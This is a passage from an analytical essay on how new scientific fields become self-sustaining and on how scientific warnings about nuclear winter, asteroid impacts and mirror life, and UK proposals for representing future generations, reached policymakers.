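Snodin was wary of histories like these because a convincing story about one field can leave out something important that nobody noticed. He and Kinniment therefore applied the same checklist to every field. They wanted to know when a field becomes *self-sustaining*, meaning it can attract the money and expertise it needs without relying on one small group of people or funding sources. They looked for steady funding from varied sources, many research groups applying for it, and agreement among researchers on the main problems. Quantum computing did not meet these criteria in 1993, when a few theorists worked on it with money for basic physics. It met them in 1996, after the discovery of Shor's algorithm, which would let a quantum computer break common codes, had led the American government to call for research proposals.

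Snodin and Kinniment judged that eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining. *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* explains how they chose the year for each one.

| Field | Self-sustaining from | Main reason for choosing that year |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted to having reactor programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop united the researchers |
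| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | *Nature* published two working examples in one issue |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | New government programmes began, and several groups were at work |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid extreme inflammation |
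| Clean (lab-grown) meat | 2013 | Developers showed a prototype burger to the public |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Never | |
| Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS) | Never | |

Atomically precise manufacturing is a later name for what Drexler proposed. SENS, a programme associated with Aubrey de Grey, aims to reverse ageing by repairing the body.

The eight successes took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years from the first deliberate work on the technology, with a median of 18. The two failures had gone 31 and 40 years without becoming self-sustaining. It may be too early to call them failures, since clean meat took 63 years and anyone who did this study in 1990, forty years after work on it began, would have counted it as a failure too.

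For each field, Snodin and Kinniment recorded whether each factor was present in each year, in most cases from 1920 to 2020. The factors included a prestigious advocate, early prototypes, and at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accepted a high risk of failure. All eight successes had such funding before they became self-sustaining, but both failures also had it for a decade or more. Most of the successes lacked a prestigious advocate, and most lacked wide public familiarity with the technology, though Snodin adds that these may still help. A field with fewer than 13 of the factors was unlikely to become self-sustaining the following year.

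Two factors completely separated the successes from the failures. All eight successful fields had early prototypes and no opposition from mainstream science in the year they became self-sustaining, while both failures still faced opposition and had no prototypes in 2020. Snodin and Kinniment count a device as a prototype if it does even part of what the finished technology would do, so a fusion reactor that produces far too few reactions to generate power still qualifies.

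### How much the pattern proves

The scores are rough. Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field, mostly using Wikipedia and web searches, and the same person scored the factors and chose the year in which the field became self-sustaining. Their guide to the data, *Overview*, describes choosing the year as the most subjective step. It also explains that they left out an eleventh technology, reusable spacecraft, because most of the work had happened outside universities.

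The separation could also be luck. There are 45 ways to pick two fields from ten, so a factor that is absent from exactly two fields and has nothing to do with success has a 1 in 45 chance of matching the two failures. A match would be fairly strong evidence if Snodin and Kinniment had picked the factor in advance, but they looked at 29. If all 29 were absent from exactly two fields and varied independently, the chance of at least one match would be about 48 per cent, and of two or more about 14 per cent. These are upper limits, because a factor that is absent from five fields, or from none, cannot match. If only six factors were absent from exactly two, the chances would be about 13 per cent and under 1 per cent.

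Snodin thinks it unlikely that both matches are luck, and on the second set of numbers he would be right if the two factors were independent. They probably aren't, since scientists may oppose a technology because nobody has built any part of it. If so, the second match adds little to the first, and a single match happens by luck too often to be strong evidence.

The dates are a bigger problem for the finding about opposition. Snodin and Kinniment scored the successes in the year each became self-sustaining and the failures in 2020. By the time many research groups are getting money from many sources, most critics have probably stopped objecting, so the lack of opposition could be a result of success. In the mid-1990s, for example, researchers found that RNA injections had deadly side effects in animals, and others concluded that the field was a dead end and not worth funding. Two scientists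 solved the problem after about a decade of work. If Snodin and Kinniment had scored RNA vaccines as of 1997, the field might have looked much more like a failure.

The finding about prototypes is more convincing, because in all eight successes the first prototype appeared after work on the technology began and no later than the year the field became self-sustaining. Snodin also ran regressions to see which factors predicted that year. When he used scores from the same year, the predictors were prototypes, strong results and a high perceived impact, but not the absence of opposition. He regards this as very weak evidence.

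The choice of failed fields may also have produced part of the pattern. Snodin and Kinniment found it hard to get information on fields that made some progress and then faded. They suspect that they picked these two because effective altruists and futurists talk about them, and that such people may be drawn to very ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject. If a field had faded because nobody cared about it, they would have found few critics of it and probably no written history.

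### Did hostility cause the failures?

Chemists could have stunted Drexler's field by scaring off students and funders. Or his claims could have been too weak to build on, which would explain both the lack of prototypes and the chemists' objections. In that case, the objections would have made little difference. Both accounts fit the pattern Snodin found.

The evidence on nanotechnology's progress somewhat favors the explanation that its claims were weak or premature. Open Philanthropy looked into atomically precise manufacturing and found little consensus on whether it is feasible. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, still describe it as at an early stage, with a literature dominated by older, speculative papers. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which hopes to build a desktop factory of this kind, says the first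 known attempt at a comprehensive experimental route to such a factory came in 2025, 39 years after *Engines of Creation*. Opponents also did not cut off all the money. According to Zyvex Labs' *Zyvex Corporation Timeline*, a company founded in 1997 to develop the technology won a significant award from a federal agency in 2001. An advocate could fairly reply that a few million dollars was too little, and that chemists' hostility kept the field from getting more.

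Like Drexler, researchers in DNA nanotechnology wanted to build precise structures out of molecules. Ned Seeman worked on it for about twenty years, largely alone, and kept producing structures that had no practical use but that other chemists could examine. Snodin thinks the field became secure in 2001, and gives the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which did not include Drexler, as one reason. Seeman's goal was more modest than Drexler's, so this comparison does not show how much of the field's success came from his results and how much from claiming less.

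Opposition to SENS seems to be at least partly about its claims themselves. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of SENS Research Foundation* records that some specialists in the biology of ageing support the programme, while others call it too speculative for the current state of biotechnology.

Scientists sometimes neglect sound claims. When Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that genes in bacteria are made of DNA, other microbiologists soon repeated the work. But according to the National Association of Scholars' *Scientific Dissent*, protein chemists suggested that traces of protein had spoiled the result, and most geneticists, who lacked the biochemistry to judge, neither accepted nor rejected it. A false claim can also help a field. In 1951 a mistaken report of controlled fusion persuaded several governments that a race had begun, and they rapidly expanded their own research.

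*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* argues instead that the pace at which scientists open new fields depends mainly on how fast they create tools, such as microscopes and statistical techniques. In Snodin's data, five of the eight successes came roughly 10 to 25 years after relevant advances in fabrication. If this explanation is right, Drexler may simply have been early, and the chemists' opinion of him mattered less than the lack of equipment for placing atoms. Quantum computing is an exception, because a mathematical discovery transformed it.

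Old grant applications and their reviews could provide better evidence by showing the order of events. Hostility did real damage if funders began rejecting technically sound proposals soon after chemists attacked the field, but probably not if well-funded projects had already failed by then. Researchers could also look for a country where scientists in neighbouring fields were friendlier, as Baker did for bioethics, and see whether the field did better there. Or a funder could pay chemists with no stake in the quarrel to attempt one important step towards an assembler. A success would suggest that others had been wrong to stay away, though one failed attempt would prove little.

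### Building a technology and warning of a danger

Existential-risk researchers mostly issue warnings, and a warning has no exact equivalent of a prototype. The scientists who rescued RNA vaccines could show sceptics a solution that worked. Someone who warns of a pandemic worse than any in history can offer only indirect evidence, because the direct demonstration would be the pandemic itself. If prototypes are what win over sceptics, researchers who warn of catastrophes will find it harder to recover from a bad start.

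Existential-risk researchers may also meet a different kind of hostility. Cryonics embarrassed cryobiologists, but cryonicists did not accuse them of endangering the world. A researcher who tells virologists or AI developers that their experiments could cause a catastrophe threatens their work, so they have more reason to exclude her than cryobiologists had to exclude cryonicists. They are also among the people best able to judge whether she is right.

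A technology field succeeds only if it lasts until the technology works, whereas a warning could succeed quickly if a government acts on it, even if the researchers then move on to other subjects. Lasting isn't always a good sign. One commenter on Snodin's post pointed out that companies might fund a field generously to bias its researchers and avoid regulation. Such a field would meet Snodin's definition of self-sustaining but might do less good than one that depended on a few well-meaning donors. Open Philanthropy examined Drexler's nanotechnology mainly as a possible source of risk, and anyone who thinks the risk is real might be glad that the field stayed small.

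Among Muehlhauser's cases, bioethics resembles existential-risk research more than any of the technology fields do. Early bioethicists were more cautious than doctors about new medical techniques, and they offered officials judgement and arguments rather than technology. But scandals and court cases created demand for their advice, and they faced little competition from American doctors.

American environmentalists also warned of a danger, and their history contradicts the idea that popular outreach should wait. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring*, her 1962 book about pesticides, for the public, and it became one of the movement's most influential texts. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named air and water pollution among the problems that most needed government attention rose from 17 to 53 per cent. But environmentalists could point to dirty rivers that people could already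 see, while existential-risk researchers are warning of an extinction that hasn't happened.

Muehlhauser thinks luck played a large part as well. One senator was responsible for the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and the main environmental groups had almost nothing to do with it. They realised only later that its vague wording let them sue federal agencies that failed to assess the environmental effects of their projects. Courts then interpreted it broadly, and these lawsuits became one of the movement's most important tools.

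## Three scientific warnings: nuclear winter, asteroids and mirror life

The scientists who warned of nuclear winter, asteroid impacts and mirror life could not point to visible damage such as polluted rivers. Each group took its warning to a different audience first. Carl Sagan, an astronomer and television presenter, told millions of magazine readers about nuclear winter eight weeks before the scientific paper came out. The scientists who argued that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs published in a journal and then debated other scientists for a decade. The biologists worried about mirror life checked the idea in private for nearly three years before publishing anything.

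### Nuclear winter

In the early 1980s the editors of *Ambio*, an environmental journal of the Swedish Academy of Sciences, planned an issue on the effects of nuclear war. They asked the chemist Paul Crutzen to write about the atmosphere. According to *Nuclear Winter: Science and Politics*, conditions favoured such a project because the peace movement had revived and spread to doctors, scientists and engineers. Crutzen was an expert on ozone, but he and his co-author, John Birks, realised that smoke from fires started by the explosions might matter more than the effects on ozone.

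Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known as TTAPS from their surname initials, took up the problem. They already had models of how dust in the air cools the ground. Sagan (1983) explained in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, that these models had reproduced the cooling measured after big volcanic eruptions, generally a fraction of a degree.

A nuclear war could do much worse because it would set cities on fire. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so the smoke keeps rising. Smoke that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years because there is no rain to wash it out, and the ground below gets darker and colder. The group's paper in *Science*, *Nuclear Winter* (1983), considered wars of several thousand megatons. In many of its simulations, smoke and dust circled the Earth within two weeks, cut sunlight to a few per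 cent of normal and lowered average land temperatures by 10 to 25°C. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* quotes the group's conclusion that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded".

Sagan's *Parade* article appeared on 30 October 1983, just before a public conference in Washington, and *Science* published the paper on 23 December. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing the historical literature, describes a campaign with a public relations firm, a tour of college campuses and a television discussion that reached tens of millions of people. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account, quotes one of the people behind the publicity, who thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped because the government restricted coverage of it and reporters came home needing something else to write about.

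Sagan's findings did go through peer review. About a hundred scientists had gone over them at a closed meeting that April, and his essay for *Foreign Affairs* cited the *Science* paper as "in press". But most scientists heard the conclusion before they could read the calculations, and they heard it from someone who was already using it to argue for a policy. In the essay, Sagan (1983) called for cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size.

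Sagan's most prominent opponent was Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, who called him a "propagandizer". Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Teller argued there were too many uncertainties to know whether the cooling would happen, not that it was impossible. Knoblauch thinks that Sagan's obvious hatred of the arms race exposed him to criticism from both supporters of the Cold War like Teller and scientists who simply wanted to look objective.

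Other researchers soon found milder effects. The TTAPS model treated land and ocean separately and used average sunlight for the whole year. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model that included the seasons and the winds that carry the ocean's warmth inland. In 1986 they reported in *Foreign Affairs* that the result would be closer to autumn than to winter and that extinction was very unlikely, though they still expected serious harm. In 1990 *Climate and Smoke*, by Turco, Toon and colleagues, described the original TTAPS numbers as first-order estimates. Ross writes that the large international studies of the 1980s reduced the most extreme freezing predictions but confirmed that a superpower war would cool the planet catastrophically.

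This record is respectable for a scientific hypothesis, but it was more awkward for a public warning, because anyone who remembered the sentence about extinction could take the correction as a retreat.

### Its effect on Reagan and Gorbachev

Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of the episode, concluded that nuclear winter was plausible but did little to shape policy. He also argued that Reagan's officials used it as a further reason for deterrence and for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the proposed missile shield. This use was symbolic, because they had already chosen both policies. Reagan himself mentioned nuclear winter in a clip shown in Retro Report's film on the subject, saying that a nuclear war would "wipe out the Earth as we know it", a belief that was compatible with wanting more missiles. Congress largely ignored the theory, although Senator William Proxmire was sympathetic.

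Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, thinks historians have dismissed the theory too quickly. He argues that it influenced the American debate and mattered more in the Soviet Union, where the authorities refused to tell the public about it. Vladimir Brodsky, a dissident in the Moscow Trust Group, held demonstrations to publicise it, and the state tried him for "aggravated hooliganism". But Gorbachev testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about the arms race, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel in an interview with Retro Report.

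Gorbachev's testimony is good evidence that he had heard of the theory and took it seriously, but much weaker evidence that he would have acted differently without it, because the Soviet economy gave him a strong reason to cut military spending anyway. Knoblauch suggests only that nuclear winter may have added to his reasons. The treaty that he and Reagan signed in December 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, but these carried only a few per cent of the two countries' warheads, and Sagan had wanted to eliminate all but a few per cent. The larger cuts came with the end of the Cold War. After that, both the debate and the research largely died down, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024).

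### The new studies of nuclear winter

Atmospheric scientists returned to nuclear winter in 2007, this time studying smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. They found that even a war of that size could cool the planet enough to damage harvests. Some of them argue that a country which launched a successful first strike would starve itself, a danger they call "self-assured destruction". Ross observes that for the next decade officials in Washington gave this work less attention than they had given Sagan's. In 2017 scientists at the American weapons laboratories began publishing on the subject again, mostly to question how severe the cooling would be.

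Congress called for an independent review of the environmental effects of nuclear war in the defence authorisation act for the 2021 fiscal year. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It proposed that future studies use four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, because many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist. Ross reports that the studies it reviewed largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the Earth, but disagree on whether the soot would get there.

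The severity of a nuclear winter depends on details nobody has measured well. The committee lacked good data on how much fuel a modern city contains, and warned that past urban fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed. It is also unknown how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain. Each step in the calculation adds uncertainty, so the estimate for harvests is less certain than the one for smoke.

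Scientists at universities and civilian agencies still tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend not to. Ross blames the laboratories' interest in an aggressive nuclear posture and complains that they don't collaborate with civilian researchers. He was writing for *Arms Control Today*, whose readers mostly favour smaller arsenals, and he accepts that neither side has been politically neutral. The committee recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the laboratories, convene the experts who will write more detailed war scenarios. If Ross is right, this puts an interested party in charge of a key input. But the agency has better access than any university to people who know how the weapons would be used.

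The United Nations General Assembly also set up a scientific panel, through a resolution adopted on 24 December 2024. UNA-UK counts 144 countries in favour. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, France, Russia and the United Kingdom cast the only votes against. China voted in favour, and the other nuclear-armed states, including the United States, abstained. The panel has 21 members and, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, must report to the Assembly in 2027. It held a consultation in New York in April 2026 and scheduled a session in Geneva for that September. The United Nations last published a study of this kind in 1988. The panel and the American review are clear cases of policy uptake, but governments have so far adopted studies of the problem and not the arsenal cuts that Sagan wanted.

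### Asteroids

An asteroid impact could darken the sky in much the same way. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel published a paper in *Science* about a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. The clay contained far more iridium than the rock around it, about 160 times the background level at a site in Denmark. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. The four scientists proposed that an asteroid roughly ten kilometres wide had thrown up enough dust to stop plants from growing. Knoblauch lists their theory among the catalysts for Sagan's work on nuclear winter.

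Many palaeontologists resented the intrusion and preferred slower causes, such as a changing climate. Luis Alvarez added to the resentment by comparing them to stamp collectors. In 1985 a *New York Times* editorial suggested that astronomers leave it to astrologers to look for the causes of earthly events in the stars. Critics also reasonably objected that nobody had found the crater. In 1991 geologists identified one of the right age, about 180 kilometres across, buried at Chicxulub in Mexico, and much of the resistance faded.

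In 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress asked NASA how to find such objects in time. The *Spaceguard Survey*, a NASA committee's 1992 response, proposed using six new telescopes to find nearly all the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within 25 years. An impact by an asteroid of that size could ruin harvests across the world. The telescopes would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

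Congress did not pay for the six telescopes. Then in July 1994 pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks the size of the Earth, which made the danger harder to ridicule. In 1998 NASA promised Congress that it would find 90 per cent of the kilometre-wide objects within ten years. It used existing telescopes, including some the Air Force had developed to track satellites, and spent about $4 million a year. It reached the target a couple of years late, and astronomers have now found more than 95 per cent.

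Astronomers can give such a percentage because asteroids can be counted. If they search the sky again and find 100 large asteroids, 95 of them already catalogued, the catalogue is probably about 95 per cent complete. The real calculation also allows for asteroids that are unusually hard to see. Members of Congress who fund the search can therefore check each year how much of it remains, whereas nobody could give Reagan a similar figure for nuclear winter.

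The search also lowered the estimated risk, although it didn't change any asteroid's path. If an object of this size hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, the chance of an impact in a given century is roughly 1 in 5,000. Astronomers have calculated the orbits of the ones they have found and expect none of them to hit in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the 5 per cent not yet found, so the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. It falls because people are now less uncertain about whether an asteroid will hit. If one had been on its way, the search would have given them time to prepare.

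In 2005 Congress set a harder target: finding 90 per cent of the objects at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. NASA missed it, and by the mid-2020s astronomers had still found somewhat under half. There are about 25,000 of these objects, and they are fainter, so the search needs better telescopes. For several years Congress required the search without adding money for it. NASA now plans to launch a space telescope for the search by 2028, at a cost of about $1.2 billion.

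Even in this case, scientists disagreed about what to do next. Teller favoured developing nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids. Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. But they could all support a search for asteroids, and Congress could fund one without deciding whether to develop the explosives.

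### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things are *chiral*, which means they could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. With some exceptions, life uses only one form of each. Natural proteins are left-handed, and DNA is right-handed. Mirror life would be an organism with all of these molecules reversed. No one has made one, and most experts think it is at least a decade away.

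Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because natural defences recognise invaders by shape. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), the chemist Jack Szostak predicts that they would completely or almost completely escape the immune system. He is certain that they would also resist ordinary bacteriophages, the viruses that kill many bacteria. A mirror bacterium that got out of a laboratory might infect people, animals and crops, and spread with little to stop it.

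The idea predates 2024. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, that chemists at Purdue University raised it briefly in 1992, after another team had made the first mirror-image protein. The magazine *Wired* mentioned it again in 2010. Biologists didn't take it seriously, because the technology seemed so far off. In 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, with no immunologist among them, met to suggest exciting projects for the National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, recalls that everybody thought it was "cool".

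That same year Open Philanthropy, whose staff had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt grew worried, but he wasn't an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would tell him what he had missed. Relman then took it to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists with the same hope, but none of them could reassure him.

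From late 2023 a larger group treated the danger as a hypothesis and asked experts to disprove it. Some of these experts had a professional stake in the research. Kate Adamala, who joined the group, had shared a grant for work towards mirror cells, worth three million dollars according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Glass, who was not persuaded at first, felt ill as he went through the arguments because he saw that his own work on synthetic cells could help someone build a mirror cell. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, initially pointed out that the body can make antibodies against any shape. He later found that the cells that first detect an invader rely on chiral sensors, so the body might never start making those antibodies.

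Before publishing, the group briefed officials from the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries published a commentary in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. They asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe. They did not ask for an end to research on mirror molecules, which could be used to make longer-lasting drugs, and JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* recommends that this research continue.

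### Official responses and remaining objections

The response was quick. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris the following June, The Debrief reported, with further meetings planned in Manchester and Singapore. By April 2026 UNESCO had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and large philanthropic funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, had said they would not pay for research leading to such cells. *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". The board wants governments to agree on red lines well before anyone could cross them.

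None of these measures is a binding law, and some specialists remain unconvinced. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, said that mirror bacteria would compete badly and not survive well, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. The main reason not to rely on this, which Douglas Cameron gave at a workshop in September 2025, is that some cells can live on molecules that have no handedness. Other critics note that certain sugars already occur in both mirror forms, even on dangerous microbes, and that the immune system recognises both.

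Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. But the Harvard geneticist George Church told Harvard Magazine that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from the published research, a remark repeated in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Zhu has an interest in keeping his field open, though Church's claim that someone could start doesn't establish that they would make any progress.

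The private consultation left basic questions open, and workshop participants were still asking how the immune system would respond to mirror organisms and whether the organisms could survive outdoors. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the participants' individual opinions, not a consensus. One said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another thought it was too early to identify ways of reducing the risk. Experiments on mirror molecules could answer some of these questions, but the most direct experiment would require a mirror organism.

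The practical argument is now about whether to make mirror ribosomes, mirror versions of the parts of a cell that build proteins. Adamala would stop short of making them, because she thinks the rest of the path to a living cell would then be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to make them because they could produce useful drugs more efficiently, and he sees a large gap between a ribosome and an organism. Ellington once put harm from mirror life at about number 382 on his list of dangers, but at the workshop he suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. In July, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that scientists were still debating where to draw that line. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life, which would help with one of the UN advisers' worries, that existing public-health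 tools might miss it.

Much of this activity also depends on one funder. Open Philanthropy paid for Esvelt's research and sent one of its scientists with Relman to persuade Glass. It also helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies to hold the workshop. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a discussion at the World Health Organization where this came up. Public funders had paid for the early science, while donors and networks associated with longtermism were behind much of the alarm. The source of the money doesn't make the immunology wrong, and the experts Relman consulted had reputations to protect. But accounts of how hard people tried to disprove the idea come mostly from those who ended up believing it.

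### Publicity first or specialists first

| | Nuclear winter | Asteroids | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Magazine article and conference, then journal paper | Journal paper, a decade of dispute, then policy report | Private checking and official briefings, then journal commentary and press |
| Main messengers | Sagan, a celebrity who opposed the arms race | Astronomers and NASA | Biologists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells |
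| First policy step | Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals | A telescope search costing a few million dollars a year | Not building something that nobody can build yet |
| Who stood to lose | Weapons laboratories and supporters of the arms build-up | Almost nobody | Few people, unless the ban extends to ribosomes |
| Answers to objections | Some before publication, most after | Mostly after publication | Many before publication, with important ones still open |

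The table gives only limited support for convincing specialists first, because Sagan also asked for far more than the others did. The warning that began with a publicity campaign met the most resistance, and the one that began with private checking got official responses within about a year and a half. But if Sagan had waited for *Science* to publish, the Reagan administration would still have wanted its missiles and Teller would still have opposed him. The campaign probably made it easier to dismiss Sagan as a propagandist, which was a real harm, though a smaller one than losing the policy.

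Comparisons within each case are more informative because fewer other factors differ. The American and Soviet governments learned about nuclear winter from the same research at about the same time, yet Gorbachev seems to have taken it more to heart than Reagan did. The order of publicity and peer review cannot explain that difference. With asteroids, the same agency asked the same legislature for help with the same danger, but it met the target that cost $4 million a year and missed the one that needed much more expensive equipment. This is the best evidence in the three cases that the price of the first step matters, although the missed target covered smaller asteroids, which threaten less harm and so gave Congress less reason to pay.

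Chemists gave much the same warning about mirror life in 1992, and nothing happened. By 2024 the technology had advanced, a funder had paid someone to look into the question, and the people giving the warning included some who had planned to do the work. It is hard to say which change mattered most, but the last had a direct effect that was missing from the nuclear winter and asteroid cases. Adamala and her colleagues could reduce the risk a little by changing their own plans, without waiting for a government, whereas Sagan had no control over nuclear weapons.

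The mirror-life campaigners have so far asked for a ban that requires researchers to give up almost nothing, and they kept most chemists on their side by exempting mirror molecules. They may soon face a harder test over mirror ribosomes. A ban on these would stop research that people want to do now, and it would have to cover China, which has funded major projects in the field. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States approach China early and avoid secrecy, because a ban agreed only among allies could provoke a race. If governments accept a limit on mirror ribosomes despite these difficulties, the case for convincing specialists first will look considerably stronger.

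Three cases are too few to separate the effects of the five differences in the table. Even if each difference had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and these cases cover only three. The cases are also all famous, and a list of published scientific warnings that everybody ignored would be much longer. It would probably include some that specialists had checked very carefully.

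Private checking also keeps rejected warnings out of public view. If Relman's colleagues had found the flaw he was hoping for, Esvelt could have dropped the subject and hardly anyone would have heard of it. The warnings that become public have already survived some criticism, as intended, but this makes it hard to tell whether officials respond to the order of events or just to better arguments. Open Philanthropy's files on biological risks may contain other alarming ideas that experts talked its staff out of. A historian with access to those files could learn how often private checking stops a false alarm, which the mirror-life story alone cannot show.

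## General catastrophic-risk policy in the UK, the US and the UN

While the warnings about nuclear winter, asteroids and mirror life each concerned a single danger, other researchers have asked governments to prepare for extreme risks as a class, through a committee, a national risk officer or an international declaration. These proposals are at a disadvantage because, as Sundaram and Mani observe, governments mostly manage catastrophes one hazard at a time. A health ministry plans for pandemics and a defence ministry plans for war, but neither has much reason to take up a proposal that covers both. The results are also hard to check, since much of what is known comes from the people who made the proposals.

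### A parliamentary group for future generations

*Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, *Futures*, February 2018) makes five main recommendations for giving people who are not yet born a voice in British politics. They are based on a comparison of institutions in six places. An anthology reprinted the full text in 2024.

Two powerful institutions for representing future generations did not last. Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations, a post created in 2008, took on more than 200 substantial cases a year and could demand an end to activities that harmed the environment. Within about four years, a new government had merged the post with others and cut its powers and budget. Israel's commission, set up in 2001, could in effect veto legislation. Parliament let it lapse after the first commissioner's five-year term, and some members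 complained that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. Finland's Committee for the Future, which has 17 members of parliament and little formal power, has survived since 1993.

Jones and colleagues concluded that politicians would probably abolish an institution strong enough to protect future generations and tolerate only one too weak to do so. They chose to start with a weak one, an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), which is an informal club of MPs and peers interested in a subject. An APPG needs only about ten members to start and has no power over legislation. They also wanted an expert panel to advise ministers, a note on long-term risks to accompany every government bill, and rights for future generations in any British Bill of Rights. In the longer term they wanted a committee of both Houses to examine each government bill.

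The group already existed when the paper appeared. FDSD's *New APPG for Cross-Party Dialogue on Future Generations* (2017), an outside account from that December, reported that it had just been set up following research at Cambridge. FDSD's *All parties for tomorrow* (2018) dates the launch to January and names the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner as chair. The researchers set up the group themselves, which explains the dates. Jones and O'Brien appear in a photograph of the group's team published by CSER, the Cambridge existential-risk centre.

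This makes the research's contribution unusually easy to establish. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's submission to a national research assessment, quotes the group's coordinator as saying the group would not exist without CSER's research, and the outside account supports that. But the recommendation was also unusually easy to carry out, because the authors needed only a few willing politicians and no government money.

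### What became of the group

The best account of the group's later years is *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, by Sam, a former member of the secretariat that ran it. Sam describes starting with about £30,000. Membership rose from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021, but Sam could not raise enough money to expand, and cut back to one day a week. A colleague, Caroline, later took over full-time. In early 2024 she had to leave because of a family emergency, and there was no steady funding to hire a replacement. The group lost its registration that March and did not hold events again until November 2025.

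Cambridge's submission had cited the group's inquiry into long-term policymaking, which began in late 2019, as one of its activities. The group interviewed senior decision-makers and nearly finished a draft report but never published it. By December 2025 the draft was out of date and needed rewriting.

The retrospective also revisits successes that the group claimed in 2020 and 2021. The House of Lords had agreed to set up a committee on risk planning, and the government had promised to review how it assessed risks. Five years later, Sam judged that Britain had made incremental improvements, though some changes might not be public. The Scottish Government's 2021 plan for a Future Generations Commissioner had made little progress and seemed somewhat unlikely to become law. The group may deserve some credit for the Lords committee, but the House confirmed it in April 2020, a month into Britain's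 first Covid lockdown, when the pandemic gave peers an obvious reason to care about risk planning.

This is a participant's account, but it is fairly credible because it reports less success than the earlier claims did. Sam was also surprised to find that other organisations had taken over some of the follow-up work. If so, the group's lapse did less damage than its own history suggests, and some of the progress might have happened without the group.

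### Lord Bird's Bill

John Bird, a member of the House of Lords and founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*, became the group's co-chair in February 2019 and visited CSER the next month. According to the University of Cambridge, CSER researchers advised on drafting his Future Generations Bill, and Bird confirmed that neither the campaign nor the draft would exist without the centre's work. The Bill proposed a commissioner for the whole UK and a joint committee of both Houses, as Jones and colleagues had recommended for the longer term.

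Bird's testimony is good evidence that CSER helped him, but he may overstate how much he depended on it. Wales had passed a Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015, which created a commissioner and placed legal duties on 44 public bodies, so Bird already had a model for a UK law.

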